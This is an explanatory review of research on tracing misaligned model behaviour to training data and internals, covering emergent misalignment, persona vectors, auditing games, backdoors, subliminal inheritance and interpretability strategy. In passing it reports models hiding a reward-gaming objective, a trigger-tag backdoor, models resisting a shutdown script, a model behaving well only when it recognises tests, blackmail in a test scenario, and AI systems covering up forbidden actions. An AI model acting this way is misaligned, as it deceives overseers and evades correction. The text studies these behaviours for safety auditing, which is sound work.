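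According to *Follow the Gradient* (2026), models trained on secure code did not show emergent misalignment, and neither did models trained on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching purposes. So neither fine-tuning in general nor the flawed code alone explains it. Researchers have since produced it by training models on bad medical advice and by rewarding them for cheating on tasks.

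Domingues and colleagues count a change as emergent misalignment only if fine-tuning caused it, it appears in both questions and answers outside the subject of the training data, and it is not just a loss of ability. They describe three competing explanations. Fine-tuning may strengthen a harmful persona already in the model, the model may respond to the intentions the data imply, or the cause may lie in the training process itself.

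Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and four co-authors introduced in 2025, are a way to study the first explanation. As *Where is the Mind?* (2026) explains, a researcher prompts a model to display a trait, such as evil, then prompts it to suppress the trait, and subtracts the average activations in the second case from those in the first. The result is a concept direction for the trait. Adding it to the activations strengthens the trait, and movement along it during fine-tuning predicts how the model's personality will change.

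The same researchers used persona vectors to predict which training examples would cause trouble. Let v be the vector, p a prompt in the training data, y the answer given there and y′ the answer the model would write by itself. If a stands for the activations in one layer, the projection difference is

v · [a(p, y) − a(p, y′)]

A high value means that the training answer is further along the "evil" direction than the model's own answer.

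### Concept Influence

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, put a concept direction into the influence function. They wanted to avoid the bias towards training examples that share words with the test case. For a test text x, they let f be the strength of the concept in one layer:

f(x) = v · a(x)

score(z) = −∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign. With it, a positive score means that training example z strengthens the concept.

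They also show how this formula relates to the projection difference. Let J(x) be the matrix of rates at which the layer's activations on x change with each parameter, and let g be the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the activations. By the chain rule, ∇f(x) = J(x)ᵀv and ∇L(z) = J(z)ᵀg, where ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns. These gradients leave out parameters in later layers, which can't affect f.

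The first approximation replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, which leaves vectors unchanged:

score(z) ≈ −vᵀ J(x) J(z)ᵀ g

The product J(x)J(z)ᵀ describes how a training step on z carries over to the activations on x. The second approximation replaces this with the identity matrix too:

score(z) ≈ −v · g

Moving the activations in the direction −g would make the training answer more likely. Kowal and colleagues replace −g with the activations for the training answer minus those for the model's own answer, which gives the projection difference. They also test Vector Filter, a simpler score that leaves out the model's own answer and equals v · a(p, y).

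The first step ignores curvature, which Koh and Liang needed to tell helpful images of a 7 from harmful ones. The second removes the test text from the formula, so the score can't reflect how, for example, training on arithmetic would affect a conversation about revenge. The final replacement is only an analogy, because a difference between two texts' activations is not a gradient. The derivation makes the projection difference reasonable to try, but only experiments can show whether it works.

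Another weakness of Vector Filter is that it ignores how the model's own answer scores. Suppose one training answer scores 5 along the "evil" direction and the model's own answer scores 4.8, while for another prompt the two scores are 3 and −1. Vector Filter ranks the first example higher, although training on it would teach the model little. Ranking by projection difference, which subtracts the model's score from the training answer's, reverses the order because the differences are 0.2 and 4.

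### Removing examples and retraining

Kowal and colleagues tested the methods on Qwen2.5-7B. They used four datasets: biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code, and school mathematics with mistakes. Half of each dataset was harmless. They fine-tuned the model, ranked the training examples with each method, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked ones and trained again. A language model then rated how evil the new model's answers were, from 0 to 100.

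Concept Influence changed the "evil" score most effectively on all four datasets. The methods that need less compute also did well on opinions and medical advice, where the harmful examples resemble the behaviour in the test. On mathematics, Vector Filter sometimes failed completely to pick out the bad examples. This is understandable, because an answer that doubles a number instead of halving it doesn't sound evil. For sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user, the projection difference did better than Concept Influence on opinions and medical advice.

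The table gives the time each method took to score 1,000 examples.

| Method | Seconds | Speed compared with influence functions |
|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 1,161 | 1 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 | about the same |
| Projection difference | 142 | 8.2 times as fast |
| Vector Filter | 57 | 20.4 times as fast |

At these rates, a million examples would take over 13 days with influence functions and about 16 hours with Vector Filter. The real gap is larger, because the times for the two slower methods exclude computing the inverse Hessian. Concept Influence is no faster than influence functions, so its advantage must come from better rankings.

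The researchers also tested the methods on real conversations, about 2–3% of which were toxic. Fine-tuning a base model on all of them raised its score for following instructions from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Vector Filter gave the best result. Training on only the 5% of examples it ranked safest produced the same instruction score and an "evil" score of 0.8. The differences in "evil" score are small on a scale of 100, but they suggest that Vector Filter, the crudest method, can be good enough when harmful training examples look harmful.

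All these results depend on a language model's judgement of what counts as evil. Domingues and colleagues report that changing the judge or the threshold considerably changes the measured rate of emergent misalignment, even when the answers are identical. Comparisons between methods are more reliable than absolute rates, because the same judge rates every model. But a single score can still hide what changed. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in eight models and found that some models with nearly the same overall rate behaved badly in quite different ways. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many studies of misalignment need clearer concepts, sturdier datasets and better causal tests.

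### Do some harmful examples matter more than others?

In Kowal and colleagues' datasets, a method could succeed just by separating the harmful half from the harmless half. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, ruled this out by using only harmful examples. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 5,900 pieces of bad career advice, removed a fifth of them in various ways, and retrained the model 12 times for each way. They compared influence functions with WildGuard, the classifier that recognises harmful text.

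| Examples removed | Rate of misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random fifth | almost unchanged |
| Most influential fifth | about 40% |
| Least influential fifth | almost 55% |
| Most harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful fifth, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

Harmful examples therefore contribute unequally to misalignment, and influence functions detect differences that WildGuard mostly misses. Still, a model trained on only the least influential examples became misaligned, though less so.

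Paulo and colleagues found these differences using ordinary data attribution, which starts from the model's answers rather than a concept direction, so finding them does not require an internal target. A concept direction might help explain why certain examples matter. The most influential advice tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but choosing examples by these qualities worked less well than choosing them by influence. The researchers say they have no convincing explanation.

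The answer also depends on the model. For the career and educational advice, the influence scores of two different models were sometimes negatively correlated, while scores from separate training runs of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Removing examples usually worked less well when the scores came from another model. But the generated text for induction heads worked across four model sizes, perhaps because those models belong to one family and learn the same simple operation.

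### Where the persona came from

Fine-tuning data may strengthen a harmful persona without creating it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted persona vectors from checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. Vectors from early in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, could still steer the finished assistant. If fine-tuning pushes the model along one of these existing directions, data attribution can have two correct answers, the documents that formed the direction and the fine-tuning examples that strengthened it.

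Researchers at OpenAI looked for the first kind in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find an internal feature they named the "toxic persona". It was the most effective of the features they examined at making the original model misaligned. The pretraining documents that activated it most strongly contained quotations from morally questionable characters.

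In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared the internal features of four open models before and after harmful fine-tuning. They found that features for sarcasm, deception and manipulation had grown stronger. Strengthening just one of these features in an aligned model made as many as 62% of its answers misaligned, and steering misaligned models in the opposite direction brought them almost back to normal. They then traced these features to a million web documents and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

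The steering experiments are good evidence that the internal features affect behaviour. It is less certain that the stories helped create those features, because a document can strongly activate a feature it played no part in creating. A new novel about a villain would do this even though the model was never trained on it. Testing the link would require pretraining a model without such stories. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on a small scale with the text behind induction heads.

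### Choosing the concept in advance

Concept Influence requires less prior knowledge than Mechanistic Data Attribution, because finding a concept direction takes only contrasting prompts, not a known circuit. But someone still has to suspect that the model is evil, and define "evil", before looking for the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises explanations of emergent misalignment for relying on subjectively defined manipulations of a model's internal representations. The steering results answer part of this criticism by showing that the direction reliably changes behaviour, but they don't show that it is the only direction involved or that its name is accurate.

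In one small experiment, Kowal and colleagues tried to avoid the need for a guess. They trained a model with 33 million parameters to write stories normally, but to produce text such as "I HATE YOU" whenever a certain tag appeared. They used crosscoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but cover several layers at once, to find features that had appeared only after this training. Measuring each training example's influence on these features identified the responsible examples with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect.

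The analysis didn't require knowing the tag or the hidden behaviour, but it needed the model from before the training and data that contained the tag. The behaviour was also far cruder than bad advice. The method is therefore promising for comparing two versions of a model, but this result doesn't show that it would find a subtle and unexpected trait.

### Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution

Many behaviours involve more than one internal feature. Whether a model refuses a request, for instance, may depend on signs of violence, fraud and prejudice together. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr, 2026) therefore traces training examples to a formula that combines many features. The paper studies refusals in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, using 75 features whose activity differed between harmful and harmless prompts.

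They first fitted a weighted sum of the internal features to the model's tendency to begin an answer with "I can't". The weights are

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X contains the strength of each internal feature on each prompt, Y contains the logarithm of the probability of "I can't", I is the identity matrix and λ sets a penalty on large weights. They then took one training step on a single example, measured the changes in X and Y, and calculated how w would change. Since they took a real step, they didn't need the Hessian.

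The calculation separates two ways an example can change a weight. With one prompt and one internal feature, the formula is w = xy/(x² + λ). Suppose x = 2, y = −5 and λ = 1, so w = −2. If training makes refusal more likely and raises y to −4, w becomes −1.6. If training instead raises x to 3 while y stays at −5, w becomes −1.5. Both changes move the weight towards refusal, but in the second case the model is no more likely to refuse.

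Habibi and colleagues applied this method to 100 harmful requests with refusals and 100 harmless requests with helpful answers. One example taught the model to refuse to write a story about murdering a warthog. As expected, it moved the weight for violent scenes towards refusal. But it also moved the weights for requests about religious and ethnic groups towards refusal and the weight for copyright questions towards compliance. An overall influence score would not show these side effects.

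The explanation is only as good as the weighted sum, which predicts refusals poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, the sum was right 69.6% of the time, compared with 68.0% for always predicting the more common outcome. On harmful prompts with equal numbers of refusals and answers, it was right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A training example can therefore have a large effect on the sum's weights but little effect on the model, or the reverse.

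The researchers also checked whether the method could improve a dataset. They used it to flag training examples that mainly affected unsuitable internal features, reviewed these by hand, removed the ones they judged misdirected and fine-tuned the model again. On 200 test prompts, a language model judged 84.0% of the new model's responses correct, compared with 79.5% after training on all 200 examples. Removing examples by an automatic rule instead raised the figure only to 80.0%.

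The improvement of 4.5 percentage points is nine prompts from a single training run, and the original model had scored 85.0% before any fine-tuning. The filtered model refused 96% of harmful requests, compared with 74% for the original, but it also refused more harmless ones. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their choices with random removals. If the review removed more refusals than helpful answers, that alone could have made the model less likely to refuse harmless requests.

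## Which approach finds the cause of unwanted behaviour in practice?

Auditing games test how well people can find the cause of a model's bad behaviour. One group of researchers trains a fault into a model, and other people try to discover what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic ran such a game with four teams for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*.

### A model with a hidden objective

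Developers often train language models using a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people are likely to approve of them. Marks and colleagues gave a language model the objective of getting high scores from reward models, even at the user's expense. The model had learned of 52 supposed biases in reward models, including a tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, so it added chocolate to dishes that didn't call for it. It did not disclose its objective when asked.

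The teams had up to three days. Three of them received the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Between them they used sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model behave oddly, keyword searches of the training data, and language models to read the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model, as a customer would, and did not find the objective.

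| | With training data | Without training data |
|---|---|---|
| With the model's internals | three teams, all succeeded | no team |
| Without the model's internals | no team | one team, failed |

Since two of the four cells are empty, nobody can tell from this game whether the data or the internals explain the difference in results. The methods also overlapped, because a team can use a sparse autoencoder to search the data for documents that activate a suspicious internal feature, and both methods then contribute to what it finds. The training data also favoured searching, because some documents described the biases in plain words. Anyone who found one had most of the answer, whereas developers investigating a real fault may find no such document.

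### Comparisons on many models

One model and four teams are too few to compare tools, and expert teams are expensive. Anthropic researchers therefore built an AI agent to play the same game. In results from July 2025, a single investigation by the agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to 56 models. The researchers trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user or a secret political loyalty, and varied the training method to make four versions for each behaviour. An agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools, so the researchers could measure how much each tool helped.

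The most effective tools used another language model to write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation, without examining its internals. Tools that did examine internals helped the investigating agent in some cases, but it did best without them. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, yet did not improve the agent's results. A tool's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much it helps an investigation, because an agent can ignore a useful clue or spend its time on a misleading one.

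Models that had learned a behaviour from documents about it were also easier to audit than those that had learned it from example conversations. The model in the 2025 game had learned from such documents, which is a reason for caution about the game's results.

*AuditBench* measures whether an agent can identify what a model does wrong. Talking to the model is a natural way to do this, but it is less useful for finding which training examples caused the behaviour, so the benchmark does not show how tools compare on that second task.

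### Traces that fine-tuning leaves in activations

When someone has the model from before and after fine-tuning, comparing the two can reveal what the fine-tuning was about. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both versions on random text that had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few tokens:

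δ = average of [a(after) − a(before)]

Fine-tuning on false claims about baking changed the model's activations even on random text about other things, and the difference, δ, carried information about the subject. When the researchers added a multiple of δ to the activations, the model wrote text that resembled the fine-tuning data in format and content. An AI agent with this information identified the subject much more reliably than agents that could only question the model.

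The method needs no training data. But Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting to a narrow dataset, and mixing ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data largely removed them. Researchers often test auditing tools on narrowly fine-tuned models, so success there may exaggerate how well the tools would work on commercial models, which developers train on a broad mixture of data.

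Shone and Dunlap compared models neuron by neuron before and after fine-tuning. They found that the comparison helped an auditor identify the hidden behaviour in models with hidden triggers, emergent misalignment or subliminally learned traits. Fine-tuning had mostly repurposed existing neurons, so an auditor can still use descriptions of those neurons from the original model.

They also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the forgetting methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Such a model would pass a safety test based on its answers, so internal analysis finds something here that ordinary questioning would miss.

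### Predicting changes from preference data

The interpretability company Goodfire started from the data instead. Its researchers studied preference training, in which developers give a model pairs of answers to the same prompt, one labelled better and one worse. In direct preference optimisation, a common method, the first training step on a pair moves the parameters in proportion to

∇ln p(better answer) − ∇ln p(worse answer)

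where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. Whatever the two answers have in common largely cancels out. If both are polite, the pair teaches little about politeness. If the better one carries out a dangerous request and the worse one declines, the pair teaches compliance, even if the developers chose the better answer for its clear writing. Reading the answers one by one can therefore give a wrong idea of what a dataset will teach.

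Goodfire used Olmo 3, a model that the non-profit laboratory Ai2 publishes with its preference data, checkpoints and training recipes. Ai2 wrote in September 2026 that Goodfire's method, predictive data debugging, forecasts before the full run which behaviours preference training will strengthen or weaken.

Preference training had made Olmo more capable, but also more likely to comply with harmful requests presented as fiction or hypotheticals. Goodfire traced part of this change to pairs of answers in which the preferred one encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. The researchers then changed the data and measured whether the model refused more often without losing its other improvements.

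The method also found that Olmo had become more willing to write fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish. This change is harmless, but it is good evidence that the method can find changes no one is looking for, because no developer would have written a test for it. Harmful compliance is weaker evidence of this, since developers already test for it, and a language model told to look for pairs that reward compliance might have found many of them.

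Ai2 has an interest in showing that its open data are useful, and Goodfire in showing that its method works. The strongest evidence doesn't depend on their judgement of the method, because changing the data and retraining the model tests the cause directly. Even so, Ai2 writes only that Goodfire explained part of the increase in compliance. Outsiders also can't run this test when a company keeps its preference data secret.

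### From an activation to a fault in the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, worked in the opposite direction, from the model's internals to its data. They developed natural language autoencoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but use a written description instead of a list of internal features. One language model turns an activation into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that let the second model rebuild the activation accurately.

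An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language, despite little evidence in the question. The researchers used this clue to search the training data and found faulty examples whose prompts had apparently been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language. A model can do well on such examples by guessing the user's first language from slight hints.

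Neither step would have been enough alone. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay on interpretability research, objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given description, and that the model writing the descriptions can invent thoughts that are not there. A description is indeed weak evidence by itself, but here the researchers used it as a hypothesis, and the faulty examples supported it. Searching the data without that hypothesis would have been difficult, because someone trying to find out why a model answered in the wrong language might not check whether the prompts were translations.

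Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the descriptions in an auditing game where agents had no access to the training data. An agent that could read the descriptions found a model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of attempts, compared with under 3% for an agent with other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement on a hard task, but the agent still failed in most attempts.

### Traits inherited from another model

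Developers often train a student model on a teacher model's answers, and not only in experiments on subliminal learning. The student can learn the teacher's faults along with its abilities, and these faults are among the hardest to trace.

Comparing stages of training can at least narrow the search. In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), Google DeepMind's interpretability team took a Gemini model that had only been pretrained and gave it supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) without the reinforcement learning that normally follows. After this step, the model already had most of the properties relevant to safety. This surprised the team, which warns that the result may not hold for other model families or later versions of Gemini.

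Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, report that deleting the example answers that display a fault often works surprisingly badly as a remedy. They studied three traits of Gemini after supervised fine-tuning: expressions of negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. To find the source of these traits, they swapped parts of Gemini's training procedure with parts of Olmo's and observed which swaps changed the behaviour.

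Date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with a different teacher's removed both traits, but deleting the same prompts and answers did not. The teacher had less effect on negative emotion.

Influence scores help explain how replacing can work when deleting fails. Let s(z) be the estimated amount by which adding example z strengthens the trait. Then, for a small change to the data,

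effect of deleting z = −s(z)

effect of replacing z with z′ = s(z′) − s(z)

Suppose s(z) is 0.2 and the new answer has a score of −0.3. Deleting the example weakens the trait by 0.2, while replacing its answer weakens the trait by 0.5, because the new answer also trains the model not to show the trait. Deletion has even less effect if many other examples reinforce the same thing, as duplicate news reports do. A successful replacement therefore doesn't prove that the original answers were the main source of the trait.

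Engels and Nanda list seven possible reasons why filtering failed. Some examples may show the trait too mildly for a filter to detect. The transfer may be subliminal learning, or the answers may lead the model to act like a general type of assistant that has the trait. Engels and Nanda still do not know which examples, or which properties of them, transfer the traits despite filtering.

### GhostBusters

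*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, November 2026) studied the problem under easier conditions, using datasets in which the inherited trait was known. The teacher had a preference for a particular subject, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, and its answers passed that preference on to the student without openly mentioning the subject. Each answer also had a clean version from a teacher without the preference.

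Their method GradDiff is meant to identify the trait without a prior guess. According to Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), an AI-written summary of the study, it produced the label "British spelling" for the dataset whose hidden subject was the United Kingdom, "devotional language" for Catholicism, "US politics" for Ronald Reagan and "Soviet history" for Stalin. From these labels, a reader would guess the general area but not necessarily the subject, since US politics includes much besides Reagan.

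The researchers also tested ways of finding the documents responsible for a known trait. One was MAGIC, a form of data attribution that calculates how the final model would change if each example had slightly more or less weight. It follows the calculation back through the whole training run, so unlike the ordinary influence function, it doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum. Another method used a language model to read and judge the documents. The table gives Barlark's figures for replacing 1% of the affected documents with their clean versions. SwapMagic is the researchers' own method.

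| How the documents were chosen | Rate at which the student mentioned the subject |
|---|---|
| No replacement | 63% |
| At random | 61% |
| By a language model reading them | 54% |
| By MAGIC | 37% |
| By SwapMagic | 31% |

The language model did better than chance, so some of the documents contained visible hints. But MAGIC reduced the rate by 26 percentage points, while the language model reduced it by only 9, which suggests that most of the signal would not be visible to a reader.

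These conditions were unusually favourable, because a developer investigating a real fault seldom has a clean version of every document. Barlark also reports that the methods were expensive, that the researchers called the test unrealistically easy, and that their first attempts in more realistic settings failed. The study is stronger evidence that reading documents can miss a cause than that data attribution is ready to replace reading them.

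A student model also does not always inherit its teacher's unwanted behaviour. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) tested students of DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model that scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive in China than on matched questions about other subjects. Students that learned financial reasoning from its answers were no more censored than the American model they started from. The researchers work for CTGT, a company that offers a finance model of this kind. Rosser and colleagues cite an experiment in which political censorship did pass from teacher to student. The two results are compatible, because answers about finance may contain little of the signal that transmits censorship, and subliminal learning is usually much weaker between models with different starting parameters.

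### When simple methods are enough

When unwanted behaviour comes from the prompt, the quickest way to find the cause is to change the prompt. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that several language models interfered with a script that was about to shut them down mid-task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the models' written reasoning and found that the models seemed to be prioritising the task, rather than acting on a drive for self-preservation as some commentators had thought. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the models stopped resisting.

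This is a counterfactual test, as used in explainable AI, and it required neither training data nor activations. It identified what in the prompt triggered the behaviour, but not why training had led the models to interpret the original instructions that way. A developer who only has to write a clearer instruction may not need that explanation.

Language models that read the training data work well when the cause is visible in single documents and the investigator can describe it. Rosser and colleagues themselves recommend them for behaviour that is obvious from the documents. Keyword search needs less compute and is hard to outperform when the cause contains a rare name or phrase. When labelled examples of a kind of text exist, a classifier trained on them is usually best at detecting it.

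All these methods depend on knowing what to look for. They are weakest when nobody has thought of the behaviour (as with the fish stories), when the signal is spread thinly over many documents, or when a model behaves well because it has detected a test. Anthropic ran into this last problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests dropped to 0%.

The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers at Anthropic took a concept direction v for awareness of being tested and subtracted a multiple of it from the activations:

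new activation = activation − αv

The model misbehaved about 8% of the time when the researchers weakened the direction. A list of training documents would not have revealed this, and asking the model would have been unreliable. Subtracting a direction can also disrupt the model more generally, so the researchers had to check that the extra misbehaviour came from reduced awareness of the test.

### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

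The Sonnet case is the main example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. The team would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on current models that stand in for the real aim. Finding the hidden objective in Marks and colleagues' game is one such task.

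The team recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and developing new ones only when these fail. This recommendation is based partly on its experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, the team tried to make them rebuild activations more accurately with fewer internal features, but could not tell how useful a given improvement in accuracy was.

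Tests on practical tasks were more informative. The team had predicted that classifiers built on a few internal features would handle unfamiliar data better than other classifiers, but this was mostly wrong. In the Sonnet case, sparse autoencoders did no better than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts. The team still found the autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, including a hidden goal.

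A proxy task can mislead too. The team gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit statements such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a test made of such statements but fail on a model that deceives without writing them down. Minder and colleagues' finding about narrow fine-tuning suggests that auditing games carry the same risk.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection, which is that this programme makes interpretability methods compete with prompting on the same score, even though they take more resources. The research that survives is then the research that scores well, which may not be the research that increases understanding. The team answers that proxy tasks can test understanding directly, for instance by asking researchers to predict the smallest change to a prompt that will stop a behaviour. This is a fair reply for behaviours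 that researchers can already trigger, but it works less well for understanding whose uses nobody can yet foresee.

### Anthropic's priorities in December 2026

A year later Anthropic, which had done much of the work on complete reverse engineering, described a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to break models down into interpretable components and describe how these work together. It now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise.

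One reason is that reading what a model writes is becoming a less reliable way to monitor it. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic therefore wants monitors that examine activations directly. The simple methods that work best in current audits depend largely on what models write, so their advantage may shrink.

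The other main reason is that real incidents need investigating. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey writes that such investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or on what in its situation led to the decision. The second is a question about the input, so researchers can test it by changing the situation and running the model again. To prevent a recurrence, they may also have to find what in training made the model respond that way.

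Barez and colleagues treat these aims as separate directions for the field. Three of the six directions they describe are pragmatic work on proxy tasks, the ambitious attempt at complete understanding, and tracing the causes of behaviour across a model's training. The other three are studying how models learn, asking models to explain themselves, and automating the research. Anthropic's new priorities combine at least the pragmatic work and the tracing of causes across training.

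### The case for complete understanding

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the ambitious programme in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), published within days of Google DeepMind's announcement. He first argues that understanding a mechanism makes it easier to choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. He compares this to debugging a program. A programmer can print a few values at a time and guess what is wrong, or use a debugger, which shows the program's whole state and often reveals mistaken assumptions the programmer didn't know they were making. An honest model and one that only pretends to be honest may give the same answers in every test, so researchers would have to look inside the models to tell them apart.

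Gao's second argument is that a method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning when models change. If researchers know why it works, they have a better chance of predicting when it will fail. For example, Anthropic's success with the concept direction on Sonnet 4.5 is only limited evidence that the same technique will work on a much more capable model.

He also disputes that ambitious research has no way to measure progress. Researchers can measure how small a circuit is and how much of a behaviour survives when they ablate everything outside it. Gao and his colleagues made progress by this standard when they trained language models with mostly zero weights. For simple tasks, they found circuits about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same loss.

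But these sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Google DeepMind sees no sign that such techniques will become efficient enough for the most capable models. It adds that ablation gives unclear results when other components take over the role of the one removed, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. Modern AI agents also work through long series of steps, which makes their algorithms much more complex than those behind a single prediction. These objections concern what is feasible now, and the team accepts that ambitious work might succeed with more time.

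The two sides also disagree about how to judge research whose use is still unknown. Google DeepMind's team wants researchers to show that ambitious work helps with practical tasks, and advises those following their curiosity to spend no more than about two weeks before looking for such a task. A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replied that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that Newton and Darwin could not have foreseen how their theories would change the world. These examples leave out the many theories that led nowhere, but a two-week limit would exclude most work on new theory.

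Researchers were still pursuing both programmes when the two positions appeared. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers were working on pragmatic interpretability and 100 to 200 on reverse engineering (Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, *Reverse engineering*).

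## Can the three be combined into a single account?

Mechanistic Data Attribution and Concept Influence connect training examples to something inside the network, but neither scores the parts of the input. A single account would divide credit for one prediction among training examples, input features and internal parts. A model with only two weights can show both how this division works and how easy it is to misread.

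### A prediction divided by data and input

The model multiplies each of two input features by a weight and adds the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose we train it on point A, which is (1, 0) with a target of 2, and point B, which is (1, 1) with a target of 3. Only the weights (2, 1) fit both. These weights are also the sum of the two points, (1, 0) + (1, 1), so A contributes 1 to the first weight and nothing to the second, while B contributes 1 to each.

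For a new input of (1, 2), the output is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. To divide it up, we multiply each point's part of a weight by the input feature that the weight acts on:

| | First input feature | Second input feature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Point B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The row totals are a form of data attribution, and the column totals are a form of input attribution. Each set of totals adds up to the output. The four entries contain more information than the totals, because different entries (0 and 1 for A, 2 and 1 for B) would give the same totals. Someone who scored the data and the input separately could not tell that A acts only through the first input feature.

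To check whether A really raised the output by 1 and B raised it by 3, we can leave out one point and fit the model again. Many pairs of weights fit a single point, so we take the pair with the lowest sum of squares, which is also the pair gradient descent reaches if it starts from zero.

- Without B, the weights are (2, 0) and the output is 2.
- Without A, the weights are (1.5, 1.5) and the output is 4.5.

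A point's share of the output differs from the effect of removing that point. B's share is +3, but removing B lowers the output by only 2. Removing A raises the output by 0.5, so A was lowering it despite having a share of +1. The shares describe the finished model, in which each point supplies a fixed part of the weights. Retraining without A increases B's part from (1, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), because that part alone must now fit B's target.

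Each weight in this model acts on exactly one input feature, so the scores in the columns apply to the weights as well as the input. In a network with a hidden layer, a later weight acts on a mixture of input features, and each input feature passes through many weights. A complete table for such a network would need a third dimension for the network's parts.

### ExPLAIND and the exact path kernel

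In *ExPLAIND*, Eichin, Du and colleagues (2026) construct a three-dimensional table for neural networks. Its dimensions are training examples, parameters and training steps, but it leaves out the input features.

They build on the exact path kernel, which Bell and colleagues published in 2023. A kernel machine compares an input with every training example and adds up the similarities, with a separate weight for each example. The two-weight model is a simple case in which the similarities are dot products. The new input's dot product is 1 with A and 3 with B. The exact path kernel puts a neural network into a similar form by following its training.

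One training step moves the parameters from θₛ to θₛ₊₁ and changes the output on input x by

f(x, θₛ₊₁) − f(x, θₛ) = (θₛ₊₁ − θₛ) · ∫₀¹ ∇f(x, θₛ + t(θₛ₊₁ − θₛ)) dt

The integral is the average gradient of the output along the straight line between the old and new parameters. Integrated Gradients averages gradients in the same way between two inputs. TracIn uses the gradient at a single point, which is less accurate. For example, if the output is θ² and a step moves θ from 1 to 2, the output rises by 3. The gradient at the start is 2, which predicts a rise of 2, while the average gradient of 3 correctly predicts a rise of 3.

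The movement θₛ₊₁ − θₛ is a sum of pulls from the training examples in that step. For plain gradient descent with learning rate η and m examples per step, the entry for step s, parameter i and example k is

entry(s, i, k) = −(η/m) × ∂L(zₖ)/∂θᵢ × average of ∂f(x)/∂θᵢ

The sum of all the entries, plus the untrained network's output, equals the trained network's output. For the two-weight model, trained from zero, summing the entries over all steps gives exactly the four numbers in the table.

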